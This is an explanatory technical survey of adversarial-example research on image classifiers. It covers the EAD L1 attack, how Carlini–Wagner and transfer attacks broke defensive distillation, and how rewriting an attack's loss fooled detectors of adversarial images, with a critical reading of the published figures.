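The L1 term has a kink where a pixel equals its original value. Ordinary gradient descent tends to jump back and forth across the kink without landing on it. EAD instead uses the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which splits each step in two. It first takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, g(x) = c·f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with learning rate α:

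z = x − α∇g(x)

It then deals with the L1 term and the box constraint together, one pixel at a time:

- If zᵢ is more than β above the original value, the new value is zᵢ − β, or 1 if that is smaller.
- If zᵢ is within β of the original value, the pixel returns to that value.
- If zᵢ is more than β below the original value, the new value is zᵢ + β, or 0 if that is larger.

With β = 0.05, three pixels might go through the second half of the step like this:

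| Original value | After the gradient step | After shrinkage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Reset, because 0.03 is less than β |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | Shrunk by 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.00 | Shrunk to 1.03, then stopped at white |

Chen and colleagues use an accelerated version, FISTA, which computes each gradient at a point y slightly ahead of the current image:

y⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + k/(k + 3)·(x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾)

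The momentum factor k/(k + 3) rises from 0 at the start to 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 97. On convex problems, FISTA's error shrinks in proportion to 1/k² instead of 1/k, but that guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

EAD searches for c in nine rounds, as Carlini's code does, but with only 1,000 steps per round. It then chooses among all the images that reached the target label, with one of two rules. The elastic-net rule selects the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule selects the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁. For small β, the elastic-net rule is almost an L2 rule. On MNIST with β = 0.001, for example, the L1 term is about 0.017 and the squared L2 distance is about 4.

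### The missing step size

Standard ISTA shrinks by the step size α times the penalty weight β. The paper's printed algorithm shrinks by β alone, and the optimality proof in the supplement also omits α.

The difference matters because α starts at 0.01. If a pixel has settled above its original value, each gradient step must raise it by exactly as much as the shrinkage lowers it. With the printed threshold, this happens where the slope of g has size β/α, but the stated problem has its minimum where the slope has size β. The printed algorithm therefore weights the L1 distance by 100β at first, and by more as α falls. In the three-pixel example, the standard threshold would be 0.0005, and the first pixel would have stayed at 0.4295 instead of returning to 0.40.

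The images that EAD finds are still adversarial, and their measured distances are still correct. But the reported values of β probably don't correspond to β in the formula, which affects the main argument for replacing tanh.

### The case against tanh

Chen and colleagues first tried adding the L1 term to the original attack and keeping the tanh substitution and Adam. The table gives the average L1 distance on MNIST for both methods, with the elastic-net rule for EAD:

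| β | EAD | Tanh with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 22.46 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 23.11 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 22.42 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 22.27 |

Raising β to 0.01 cut EAD's L1 distance by 40% but barely affected the tanh version or three other optimizers. Chen and colleagues concluded that tanh was inadequate for this problem because ordinary gradient methods are inefficient on functions with kinks.

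The missing step size suggests a simpler explanation. The tanh version minimizes the formula as written. At β = 0.01, an L1 distance of 22 adds only 0.22 to the total, while the squared L2 distance adds about 4, so the L1 term would have little effect on the image even with a perfect optimizer. If the code uses the printed threshold, EAD's runs at β = 0.01 effectively gave the L1 distance a weight of at least 1 rather than 0.01.

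A fairer test would then compare the tanh version at β = 0.01 with EAD at β = 0.0001. On MNIST, the average L1 distance is 22.27 for tanh and 20.98 for EAD, and for the easiest targets the distances are 12.98 and 12.79. The CIFAR-10 results also fit this explanation. The squared L2 distance on CIFAR-10 is only about 0.15, so a β of 0.01 makes the two penalties about equal, and the tanh version's average L1 distance did fall, from 13.62 to 11.51, compared with 10.40 for EAD at β = 0.0001. Shrinkage still does better, and it can return pixels exactly to their original values, but its advantage is much smaller than in the published comparison.

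### Results on undefended networks

For their main results, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001. They attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Carlini and Wagner's design, and Inception v3 for ImageNet. Both attacks always succeeded. The table gives average-case distances, with the L1 rule for EAD:

| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
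| MNIST | EAD | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | EAD | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

EAD reduced the L1 distance by 37% on MNIST and 82% on ImageNet, but it increased the other two distances. On ImageNet, the L2 distance more than doubled, and the largest change to any color value rose from about 8 brightness levels to about 75. Chen and colleagues still describe EAD's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet examples as visually indistinguishable from the originals.

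A larger β didn't always reduce the L1 distance. With the L1 rule on CIFAR-10, the average distance was lowest (5.15) at β = 0.005 and rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinking.

The EAD paper also compares its attack with an existing L1 method, an iterative gradient attack, whose average L1 distances were 32.94 on MNIST and 526.4 on ImageNet. This method was a weak competitor, since even the L2 attack achieved smaller L1 distances. The iterative method's steps follow the same direction as those of its L2 version and differ only in scale, so it changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient.

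### Transfer to a distilled network

Chen and colleagues repeated a transfer test of Carlini and Wagner's, making adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and trying them on a defensively distilled one. The table shows how often the distilled network gave the chosen label, for randomly chosen targets:

| Confidence κ | Carlini–Wagner L2 | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, L1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
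| 0 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% | 89.6% |

EAD's best success rate was nearly 99%, at κ = 50, and the L2 attack's was about 87%, at κ = 40. For the hardest targets, EAD's best rate was 87.0% and the L2 attack's was 30.5%.

The L2 attack transferred slightly better at κ = 20 and 30, however, and EAD's advantage at higher κ may come more from its optimizer than from the L1 distance. Chen and colleagues suggest that success falls at high κ because the optimizer can't reach the required margin even on the network it is attacking. An example that the attack never found counts as a failure to transfer. At equal κ, EAD's examples had smaller L1 distances, so they transferred better for a given total change.

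The L1 examples also did better against MagNet, a defense covered in a later section. *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information for Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports that, at κ = 15 on MNIST, MagNet correctly handled 90.0% of the L2 attack's examples but only 9.7% of EAD's.

### L1 attacks on adversarially trained networks

In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD adversarial examples that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, then invited others to attack it under the same limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, ignored the limit. They made adversarial examples against three undefended networks at once and tested whether these transferred to the Madry network, so the attack was not white-box.

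| Attack | Targeted success | L1 | Untargeted success | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 | 39.9% | 19.2 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 94.5% | 34.3 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 99.6% | 57.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 99.1% | 78.7 |
| PGD, best setting | 68.5% | 188.3 | 99.9% | 270.5 |

Varying β, the weight on EAD's L1 penalty, helps separate the penalty's effect from the optimizer's. At κ = 50, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 barely changed EAD's targeted success rate, which went from 98.7% to 98.5%. At κ = 10, the same change raised the rate from 1.4% to 27.4%, compared with 1.1% for the L2 attack. The larger penalty therefore helped more when the attack aimed for lower confidence.

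It is debatable whether this test was fair. EAD's largest pixel changes averaged between 0.8 and 1, so some pixels changed nearly from black to white. Madry and colleagues had trained their model to resist changes of at most 0.3, and an attack that exceeds that limit doesn't show that the model fails within it.

Sharma and Chen reply that the limit is unrealistic, because a real attacker cares about how an image looks, not its largest pixel change. PGD leaves visible noise across the whole digit even at an L∞ distance of 0.3. At about 0.8, EAD's digits look much cleaner than PGD's. But comparing the attacks at equal L∞ distance favors EAD, because PGD may then change every pixel by as much as EAD's largest change.

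EAD's most successful examples also had large distortions. An average MNIST digit has a total brightness of about 102, so an L1 distance of 93.5 is nearly enough to erase it. The untargeted attack at κ = 30 is better evidence, because it fooled the network 94.5% of the time with an L1 distance of about a third of that brightness.

Training with a larger L∞ limit didn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen raised the limit from 0.3 to 0.4, the network's accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unchanged images, which is what it would score by labeling every digit a 1. At 0.5 or above, training can't succeed because an attacker could turn every image into the same flat gray.

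Chen and colleagues added 9,000 L1 adversarial examples from the elastic-net attack (EAD) to the training set of an MNIST network, retrained it and attacked it again. EAD still succeeded every time, but the average L1 distance of its examples rose from 14.11 to 17.04. Training with 9,000 examples from the L2 attack raised that distance only to 15.49.

White-box tests on CIFAR-10 give a clearer picture of how little L∞ training helps against L1 attacks. *Mind the box* measured how often adversarially trained networks stayed correct when an attacker could make changes with a total L1 distance of up to 12:

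| Distance used in training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Under EAD | Under L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 88.7% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| L2 | 91.5% | 36.4% | 26.9% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together | 82.0% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| L1 | 87.1% | 63.3% | 60.3% |

The usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, allows a total L1 change of up to 96 over the image's 3,072 color values. Training under that limit can expose a network to totals much larger than 12, but never to a large change in a single value. An L1 attack is a fair test of any claim that such a network resists small changes in general, though it can't refute a claim limited to L∞.

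### What replaced EAD

The table above also shows why researchers moved on from EAD. With 9,000 steps per image, EAD reduced the L∞-trained network's accuracy to 12.5%, while L1-AutoAttack reduced it to 4.9%. Someone relying on EAD would have overestimated the network's robustness.

L1-AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks built around L1-APGD, which accounts for most of its strength. L1-APGD maximizes the classifier's error within a given L1 distance instead of looking for the closest adversarial example. Pixel values can change only until they reach black or white, so the best step under an L1 budget spreads over several values. Without those limits, the steepest step would put the whole change into the one value with the largest slope. L1-APGD begins by changing a fifth of the values at each step and later changes fewer. It also starts with three times the permitted distance, then reduces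 this to twice and finally to the actual limit.

After each step, L1-APGD applies the exact projection described earlier. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, write this kind of projection as a shrinkage followed by clipping. This is the same operation as in EAD, except that the L1 budget determines the threshold. For the three pixels in the earlier example, a budget of 0.17 gives a threshold of exactly 0.05.

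Like EAD, two other successors look for the closest adversarial example. PDPGD also uses shrinkage steps, but it adjusts the loss weight during a single run instead of searching over c in separate rounds. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) keeps the image within a distance limit that it tightens after each success and loosens after each failure.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues ranked PDPGD first for L1 on CIFAR-10, with an optimality score of 93.2%. Foolbox's version of EAD came fifth with about 70%, and on one adversarially trained network it scored only 48%. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 53.3%, among the worst of the L1 attacks. EAD did better on ImageNet, where Foolbox's version scored 90.7%, compared with 98% for L1-APGD, and took about a fourteenth of L1-APGD's time.

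By 2026, EAD was mostly a historical reference. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) left it out of the pool of attacks from which they built combinations. Their L1 combination consists of PDPGD, FMN and a version of APGD that searches for the smallest distance. With its largest budget, the combination matched or beat L1-AutoAttack's optimality score on all 13 networks held out for testing.

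Shirian and colleagues asked whether L1 attacks need their typical large single-pixel changes. They tested L1-APGD, FMN and SLIDE, an older projected-gradient attack, and cited EAD only as earlier work. On undefended networks, the attacks mostly did not need such large changes. When each color value could change by at most 32 brightness levels, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, provided the limit applied while they ran. Clipping a finished perturbation to the same limit reduced success by up to 88 percentage points more. On adversarially trained networks, the effect of the limit varied much more across networks and attacks.

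## How the attacks broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation had stopped the JSMA attack almost completely, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks made distilled networks output the attacker's chosen label every time. Most of the older attacks had failed because distillation made the gradients they relied on too small to store as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

### The defense and the reasons for it

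Engineers normally use distillation to compress a network, training a small one on the outputs of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used distillation for security instead. Their version adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ/T)

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. The logits (6, 2, 0), for example, give 98%, 1.8% and 0.2% at T = 1, but 45%, 30% and 25% at T = 10. The defense has four steps:

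1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run every training image through the teacher at the same T and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to help because they carry more information. A teacher might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which tells the second network that the two digits look alike. An ordinary label would push it to be certain. They also had an argument about slopes. At temperature T, the slope of a class's probability with respect to pixel j is

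∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T)·Fᵢ·(∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ Fₗ·∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For fixed logits, a higher softmax temperature T makes the derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the input smaller, so changing a pixel should have less effect. Papernot et al. thought the reduced sensitivity would remain in the network's weights after the temperature went back to 1, though they described this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

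Their measurements seemed to confirm it. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. JSMA's success rate also fell as the temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
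| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The row for T = 1 gives reason to doubt the defense. The second network still learned from soft labels, yet JSMA succeeded about as often as without distillation, so whatever stopped the attack came from the high temperature. Papernot and colleagues didn't draw this conclusion, and they argued that even an attacker who knew about the defense would have no clear way to adapt.

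### Larger logits, unchanged labels

The slope argument wrongly assumes that the logits stay the same when T rises. Training rewards the network for giving the right class a high probability, so if the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can compensate by making its logits 100 times larger.

Carlini and Wagner found that distilling a network at T = 100 made its logits about 83 times as large. The mean L1 norm of an image's logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one. The logits' slopes grow along with the logits, which cancels most of the factor 1/T in the formula.

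Setting the temperature to 1 then removes the division but leaves the large logits. As in the earlier example with logits (800, 200, 100), the other classes' probabilities round to 0, and so do the slopes. Any attack that computes its gradient through the probabilities therefore gets zero for every pixel.

Switching to T = 1 after training scales the logits but doesn't change any labels, so every adversarial example that existed at the training temperature still exists. The switch is therefore gradient masking, and any real gain in robustness would have to come from the training.

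### Why the earlier attacks failed

When the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, L-BFGS cannot find a direction to move in and stops at the original image. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS works again with their logit-based loss, or with cross-entropy if the attacker first divides the logits by the distillation temperature T. They trace DeepFool's failure to the same vanishing gradients.

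JSMA has two forms, and Papernot and colleagues confirmed to Carlini and Wagner that they had tested distillation with the one based on probabilities. This form cannot select any pixels to change when every slope is zero, because no pair of pixels then raises the target's probability.

The other form of JSMA uses the slopes of the logits, which don't vanish, but it fails because it treats all logits as equally important. Suppose the target class has a logit of 0, the current class has 5 and a third class has −100. Changing two pixels would raise the target to 10, leave the current class at 5 and raise the third class to −85. This would flip the label to the target, and the third class would remain almost impossible. But JSMA rejects the pair because the combined logits of the other classes would rise by 15.

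Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits larger, but their size can't fully explain the effect. Multiplying every logit by 100 would multiply all of JSMA's slopes by 100 without changing their signs or the ranking of the pairs, so the attack would pick the same pixels. Distillation must also change the logits relative to one another, perhaps by letting those of unlikely classes vary more. Carlini and Wagner give only the logits' overall size, which isn't enough to show whether this happens.

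### The first break

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner showed that a few changes to JSMA were enough to defeat the defense on MNIST. They used the slopes of the probabilities, but divided the logits by T first so that the slopes didn't vanish. They also replaced JSMA's product of two scores with a difference, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. With F̂ = softmax(Z/T), each step picks the pixel p with the largest value of

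2·∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

Because the probabilities always add up to 1, their slopes add up to zero and the second term disappears. The modified attack therefore picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

The modified attack reached the chosen label in 96.4% of attempts against a network distilled at T = 100. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.6% of the image (the paper gives 4.7% because it counts 768 pixels in an MNIST image instead of 784). The original JSMA results had suggested that an attacker would need to change about 14% of the pixels. The modified attack also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100.

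On a network without distillation, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, so the distilled network was slightly easier to fool. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had modified the attack with distilled networks in mind. They concluded that distillation made a network no more secure, and advised finding out why an attack fails before trusting the defense.

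### The full attacks

For the longer paper, Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, the setting that had worked best for the defense. Their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks succeeded on every attempt. The attacks needed no changes because they use the logit margin, which is computed before the softmax.

The distances give a less one-sided picture than the success rates. The table shows the mean for randomly chosen targets:

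| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner describe the value of distillation as "only marginal", saying that their L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse against it and their L∞ attack about equally well. This fits the MNIST results and the L0 results on CIFAR-10, but the L2 and L∞ distances on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled. For the hardest targets, the L∞ distance doubled from 0.019 to 0.038. For the easiest targets, the paper gives an L∞ distance of 0.002, which would be a large improvement for the attacker but is probably a misprint for 0.02. The images are rounded to whole brightness levels, and 0.002 is only half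 a level, so the average could be that small only if about half the images needed no change.

Whether an 82% increase matters depends on what the defense is for. An L2 distance of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 is a root-mean-square change of about 2.8 brightness levels per color value, up from 1.5, and is still less than the 0.85 that DeepFool needed on the ordinary network. The increase barely hinders an attacker who wants a change that people won't notice. "Marginal" seems right compared with the original claim that attacks would almost always fail, but it understates the CIFAR-10 increase.

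The increase may not reflect real robustness, since the attacks may have worked less well on the distilled networks. The comparison also doesn't show how much the distances vary between training runs.

### Temperature and soft labels

Carlini and Wagner tested whether higher distillation temperatures made networks more robust by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. Greater robustness should increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as temperature rose, as in the original work on defensive distillation, but the mean distance found by Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack did not increase with temperature (the correlation was −0.05).

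On MNIST, temperature determined whether JSMA worked but not how close the adversarial examples were to the original images. If the 25% increase in L2 distance there is real, it probably came from something other than the high temperature. Carlini and Wagner report no test of temperature's effect on distance for CIFAR-10, where the increase was larger. Their CIFAR-10 network overfit badly, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones. One guess is that soft labels reduced the overfitting and moved the boundaries a little farther from the images.

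Defensive distillation doesn't seem to have needed soft labels to stop the older attacks. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained a single network without a teacher, using a high temperature and the ordinary labels, then set T to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as a network trained with the full defense. This agrees with the JSMA results at T = 1, where soft labels without a high temperature gave almost no protection.

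### The second break, by transfer

A defense must also stop adversarial examples made on another network from transferring to the defended one, because an attacker can make them without the defended network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner expected an example to transfer more often if the first network misclassified it by a wide margin, so they raised the attack's confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40.

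Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training images. They then tested adversarial examples made for the first network on the second. The success rate rose steadily until κ reached about 20, then leveled off near 100%. A κ of 20 requires the target class to be about 485 million times as probable as any other class on the first network.

When Carlini and Wagner replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100, the examples still transferred, but distillation made this harder, and the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. Carlini and Wagner don't say how much the images had changed at that setting. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, the L2 attack succeeded about 87% of the time at κ = 40, so the 100% figure may depend on the networks and on how one counts failures.

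The defense's inventors broke it by transfer too, with an attacker who sees only the defended model's labels. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked MNIST networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100. Their attacker trains a substitute network on images labeled by the defended model. After each round of training, the attacker uses the substitute's gradients to make new images that reveal more about the defended model's boundaries, then has the defended model label them. After several rounds, the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and uses the resulting images against the defended model.

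The same method failed when run directly on the distilled network, but it succeeded through the substitute at every temperature. The substitute is an ordinary network, so its gradients are intact. The paper calls this kind of defense gradient masking.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* suggests that distillation shrinks the gradients only in small neighborhoods around the training images, so larger changes to an image avoid this effect. Katzir and Elovici object that the gradients vanish wherever the network is confident and correct, whether or not a training image is nearby. In their view, the attack works because an image that fools an ordinary network will probably also fool the distilled network, and distillation only makes the distilled network more certain of the wrong answer.

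### Whether simpler attacks would have been enough

Later experiments suggest that much simpler attacks could have broken defensive distillation than the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which became known for defeating it. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distilled networks at T = 50 for MNIST and two other datasets. The untargeted fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, usually left MNIST images unchanged because the gradients had rounded to zero and the sign of zero is zero. The targeted version worked, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable to it as the other networks in the study. Against adversarial examples made on different networks, the distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

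Katzir and Elovici explain the difference with a standard formula. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the one named in the loss. On a distilled network, the true class has a probability of almost 1 and every other class almost 0:

| Logit | Untargeted attack (loss names the true class) | Targeted attack (loss names the target) |
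|---|---|---|
| True class | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Target class | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

They tested this on networks that only had to tell two digits apart, distilled at T = 30. With two classes, avoiding the right label and reaching the wrong one are the same goal. Even so, distillation blocked the untargeted gradient sign attacks but not the targeted ones or the Carlini–Wagner attack. JSMA is targeted but still failed. They attribute this to the part of JSMA that lowers the true class's probability, but the vanishing slopes of the probabilities are a simpler explanation, since the target's probability is affected too.

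Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation can protect a network completely against untargeted attacks, but their two-class experiment suggests a narrower conclusion. With two classes, both versions of the attack compute a multiple of the same vector, ∇Zₜ − ∇Zᵣ, where r is the true class and t is the other one. The untargeted attack multiplies this vector by the probability of t, and the targeted attack multiplies it by the probability of r. If r's logit is 180 higher than t's, the probability of t is about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹, which a 32-bit program stores as 0, and the probability of r is almost exactly 1.

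The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, so the two versions produce different images only because of rounding. An untargeted attacker can avoid the problem by using the logit margin or by running a targeted attack for each wrong class.

These results seem to conflict with those of Carlini and Wagner, who report that L-BFGS failed even though it is also targeted and uses cross-entropy. The implementations probably differed. Code that computes the logarithm and softmax in a single operation gets the slopes of 1 and −1 shown above, while code that computes the probabilities first runs into the rounding problem described earlier. Simple targeted attacks are therefore enough to break distillation if the code avoids this rounding problem, but they are less useful for measuring how close the nearest adversarial example is.

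Katzir and Elovici argue that no one can block targeted attacks without making the network impossible to train, because attackers and trainers both need a large gradient when the network's output disagrees with a chosen label. This argument rules out defenses that remove the gradient, but not ones that keep it and move the decision boundaries farther from the images, so that the attacker has to change each image more. Adversarial training does this to some extent, and networks still learn under it.

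### An unexplained result with fast gradient sign

Dividing the logits by T repaired L-BFGS and JSMA, but Carlini and Wagner write that distillation remained effective against the fast gradient sign method even after the division. It should have repaired this method too, and they could not explain why it didn't.

The evidence for this claim is thin. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate, and the short report they cite, by Papernot and McDaniel, doesn't mention rescaled logits. If the result is right, vanishing gradients can't be the cause of the attack's failure, because dividing the logits makes them about as large as an ordinary network's, and the attack ignores the size of the gradient.

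One possibility is that the gradient points in a misleading direction. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, which in that report was 0.3 for every pixel, large enough for the gradient to change along the way. The modified JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attacks recompute the gradient as they go. The result doesn't suggest that the distilled network is safe from such changes, since fast gradient sign examples made on a substitute network fooled it at every temperature.

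### The defenders' reply

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that both transfer and optimization attacks could defeat their defense, and they proposed a new version. It drops the high temperature and keeps T at 1 throughout. The second network no longer learns the first one's class probabilities. It learns how uncertain the first network was about each image:

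1. Train the first network in the usual way.
2. Run each training image through it 20 times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Measure how much the logits vary from one pass to the next.
3. Give the second network an extra "outlier" class. Label each training image partly as its correct class and partly as an outlier, with a larger outlier share if the logits varied more.
4. Train the second network on these labels, with an added penalty based on its logits.

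The outlier share of an image's label is 0.9 times the image's variation divided by the largest variation in the training set. For example, an image with a third of the largest variation gets a label that is 30% outlier and 70% correct class. The second network is meant to put adversarial images in the outlier class because they are unlike the training data.

The penalty in step 4 resembles the Carlini–Wagner loss, but is used for defense. It compares the correct class's logit with the highest other logit and has a cutoff at 40. As printed, the penalty has the same value for every correctly classified image, so it would have no effect on them. The signs are evidently wrong, and the penalty was presumably meant to reward the correct class for leading by up to 40.

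Papernot and McDaniel tested the new version only on MNIST. Its accuracy was 97.28%, against 98.41% for an ordinary network, and it labeled fewer than 1% of unaltered images as outliers. They attacked it with a non-sign form of the fast gradient method, with JSMA, and with a Carlini–Wagner attack using the AdaDelta optimizer. An undefended network had error rates of 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% under these attacks. When the L2 distance was below 4, the new defense correctly labeled or flagged as outliers a large share of the examples from the first two attacks. Above 5, the changes began to alter the digits visibly.

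The new version did less well against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Papernot and McDaniel found that some examples still evaded the defense when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Examples transferred from other networks, both defended and undefended, worked about as well as direct attacks. They took this as a sign that the new version doesn't rely on gradient masking, since a masked network would be much easier to fool by transfer than directly.

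Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and the results were more modest than the original claim. The defense lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and its benefit shrank as the changes to the images grew. Five years later, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) summed up the new version by repeating its inventors' conclusion that its main appeal was not needing adversarial examples for training.

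## Rewriting the loss to fool ten detectors

The outlier class that Papernot and McDaniel added to distillation was one of several attempts in 2017 to flag adversarial images instead of labeling them correctly. A component that does this is called a detector. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and got adversarial examples past all of them. They used their L2 attack throughout. When a detector stopped the standard version, they kept the optimizer and rewrote the loss so that minimizing it also meant fooling the detector.

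### Three attackers

A detector that catches every known attack may still be easy to fool for someone who knows it is there. Carlini and Wagner therefore considered three attackers, who differ in what they know:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the classifier alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters as well as the classifier's and tries to fool both at once.
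- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data.

The limited-knowledge attacker trains a similar detector on other data, creates images that fool it, and hopes they also fool the original detector. This test is worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack works. If an attacker can succeed without knowing about the detector, they don't need to know more, and if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker who knows less will fail too.

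All the attacks were targeted. Carlini and Wagner measured each scheme's strength by the mean L2 distance between the original images and the adversarial examples that got past it. On MNIST, the mean distance for an unprotected network was 2.05. A useful detector would increase that distance until people could see the changes.

### Turning the detector into an extra class

Suppose a classifier has N classes and the logits Z(x), and a separate detector has a single logit A(x), which is positive when the estimated probability that the image is adversarial is above one half. The attacker needs an image for which the target has the highest class logit and A is negative. The L2 attack makes one class outscore the rest, so Carlini and Wagner turned the detector into one more class to outscore. Their combined classifier G has N + 1 outputs:

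G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ᵢ = (A(x) + 1)·maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

Let M be the classifier's highest logit. As long as M is positive, the extra "adversarial" class's logit, (A + 1)·M, is greater than M exactly when A is greater than 0, which is when the detector flags the image. G therefore labels flagged images "adversarial" and gives all others the classifier's own label. Any image that G assigns to the target class has the target label and passes the detector, so the attacker can run the ordinary L2 attack with G in place of Z.

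Once the target has the highest class logit, M equals Zₜ, and the extra class leads the target by

(A + 1)·Zₜ − Zₜ = A·Zₜ

The optimizer must reduce this product to zero. Both factors are logits, so the loss stays on a fairly steady scale, as the ordinary logit margin does, and a single value of c can work for the whole run.

Take a three-class network with the second class as the target and κ at 0:

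| Image | Class logits | Detector's logit | "Adversarial" score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 2, 1 | −3 | −2 × 8 = −16 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Fools the classifier only | 5, 6, 1 | 2 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 18 − 6 = 12 |
| Fools both | 5.5, 6, 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0 |

The ordinary attack would count the image in the middle row as a success, since the target already leads the other two classes. With G, the loss for that image is 12, twice its value at the original image, so the optimizer has to change the image in a different way. In the last row, the target's score of 6 is higher than both the first class's 5.5 and the detector's 5.4.

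The formula works only if the highest class logit, M, is positive, which Carlini and Wagner don't state. Suppose the class logits are (−3, −2, −5) and the detector's logit, A, is 2, an 88% probability that the image is adversarial. The extra score is 3 × −2 = −6, which is below the target's −2, so G accepts an image that the detector flags. If A is −0.5 instead, the extra score is −1, and G rejects an image that the detector would pass. Their attacks worked, so the highest logits were presumably positive in practice. Using M + A as the extra score would avoid the problem, because it exceeds M exactly when A is positive, whatever the sign of M.

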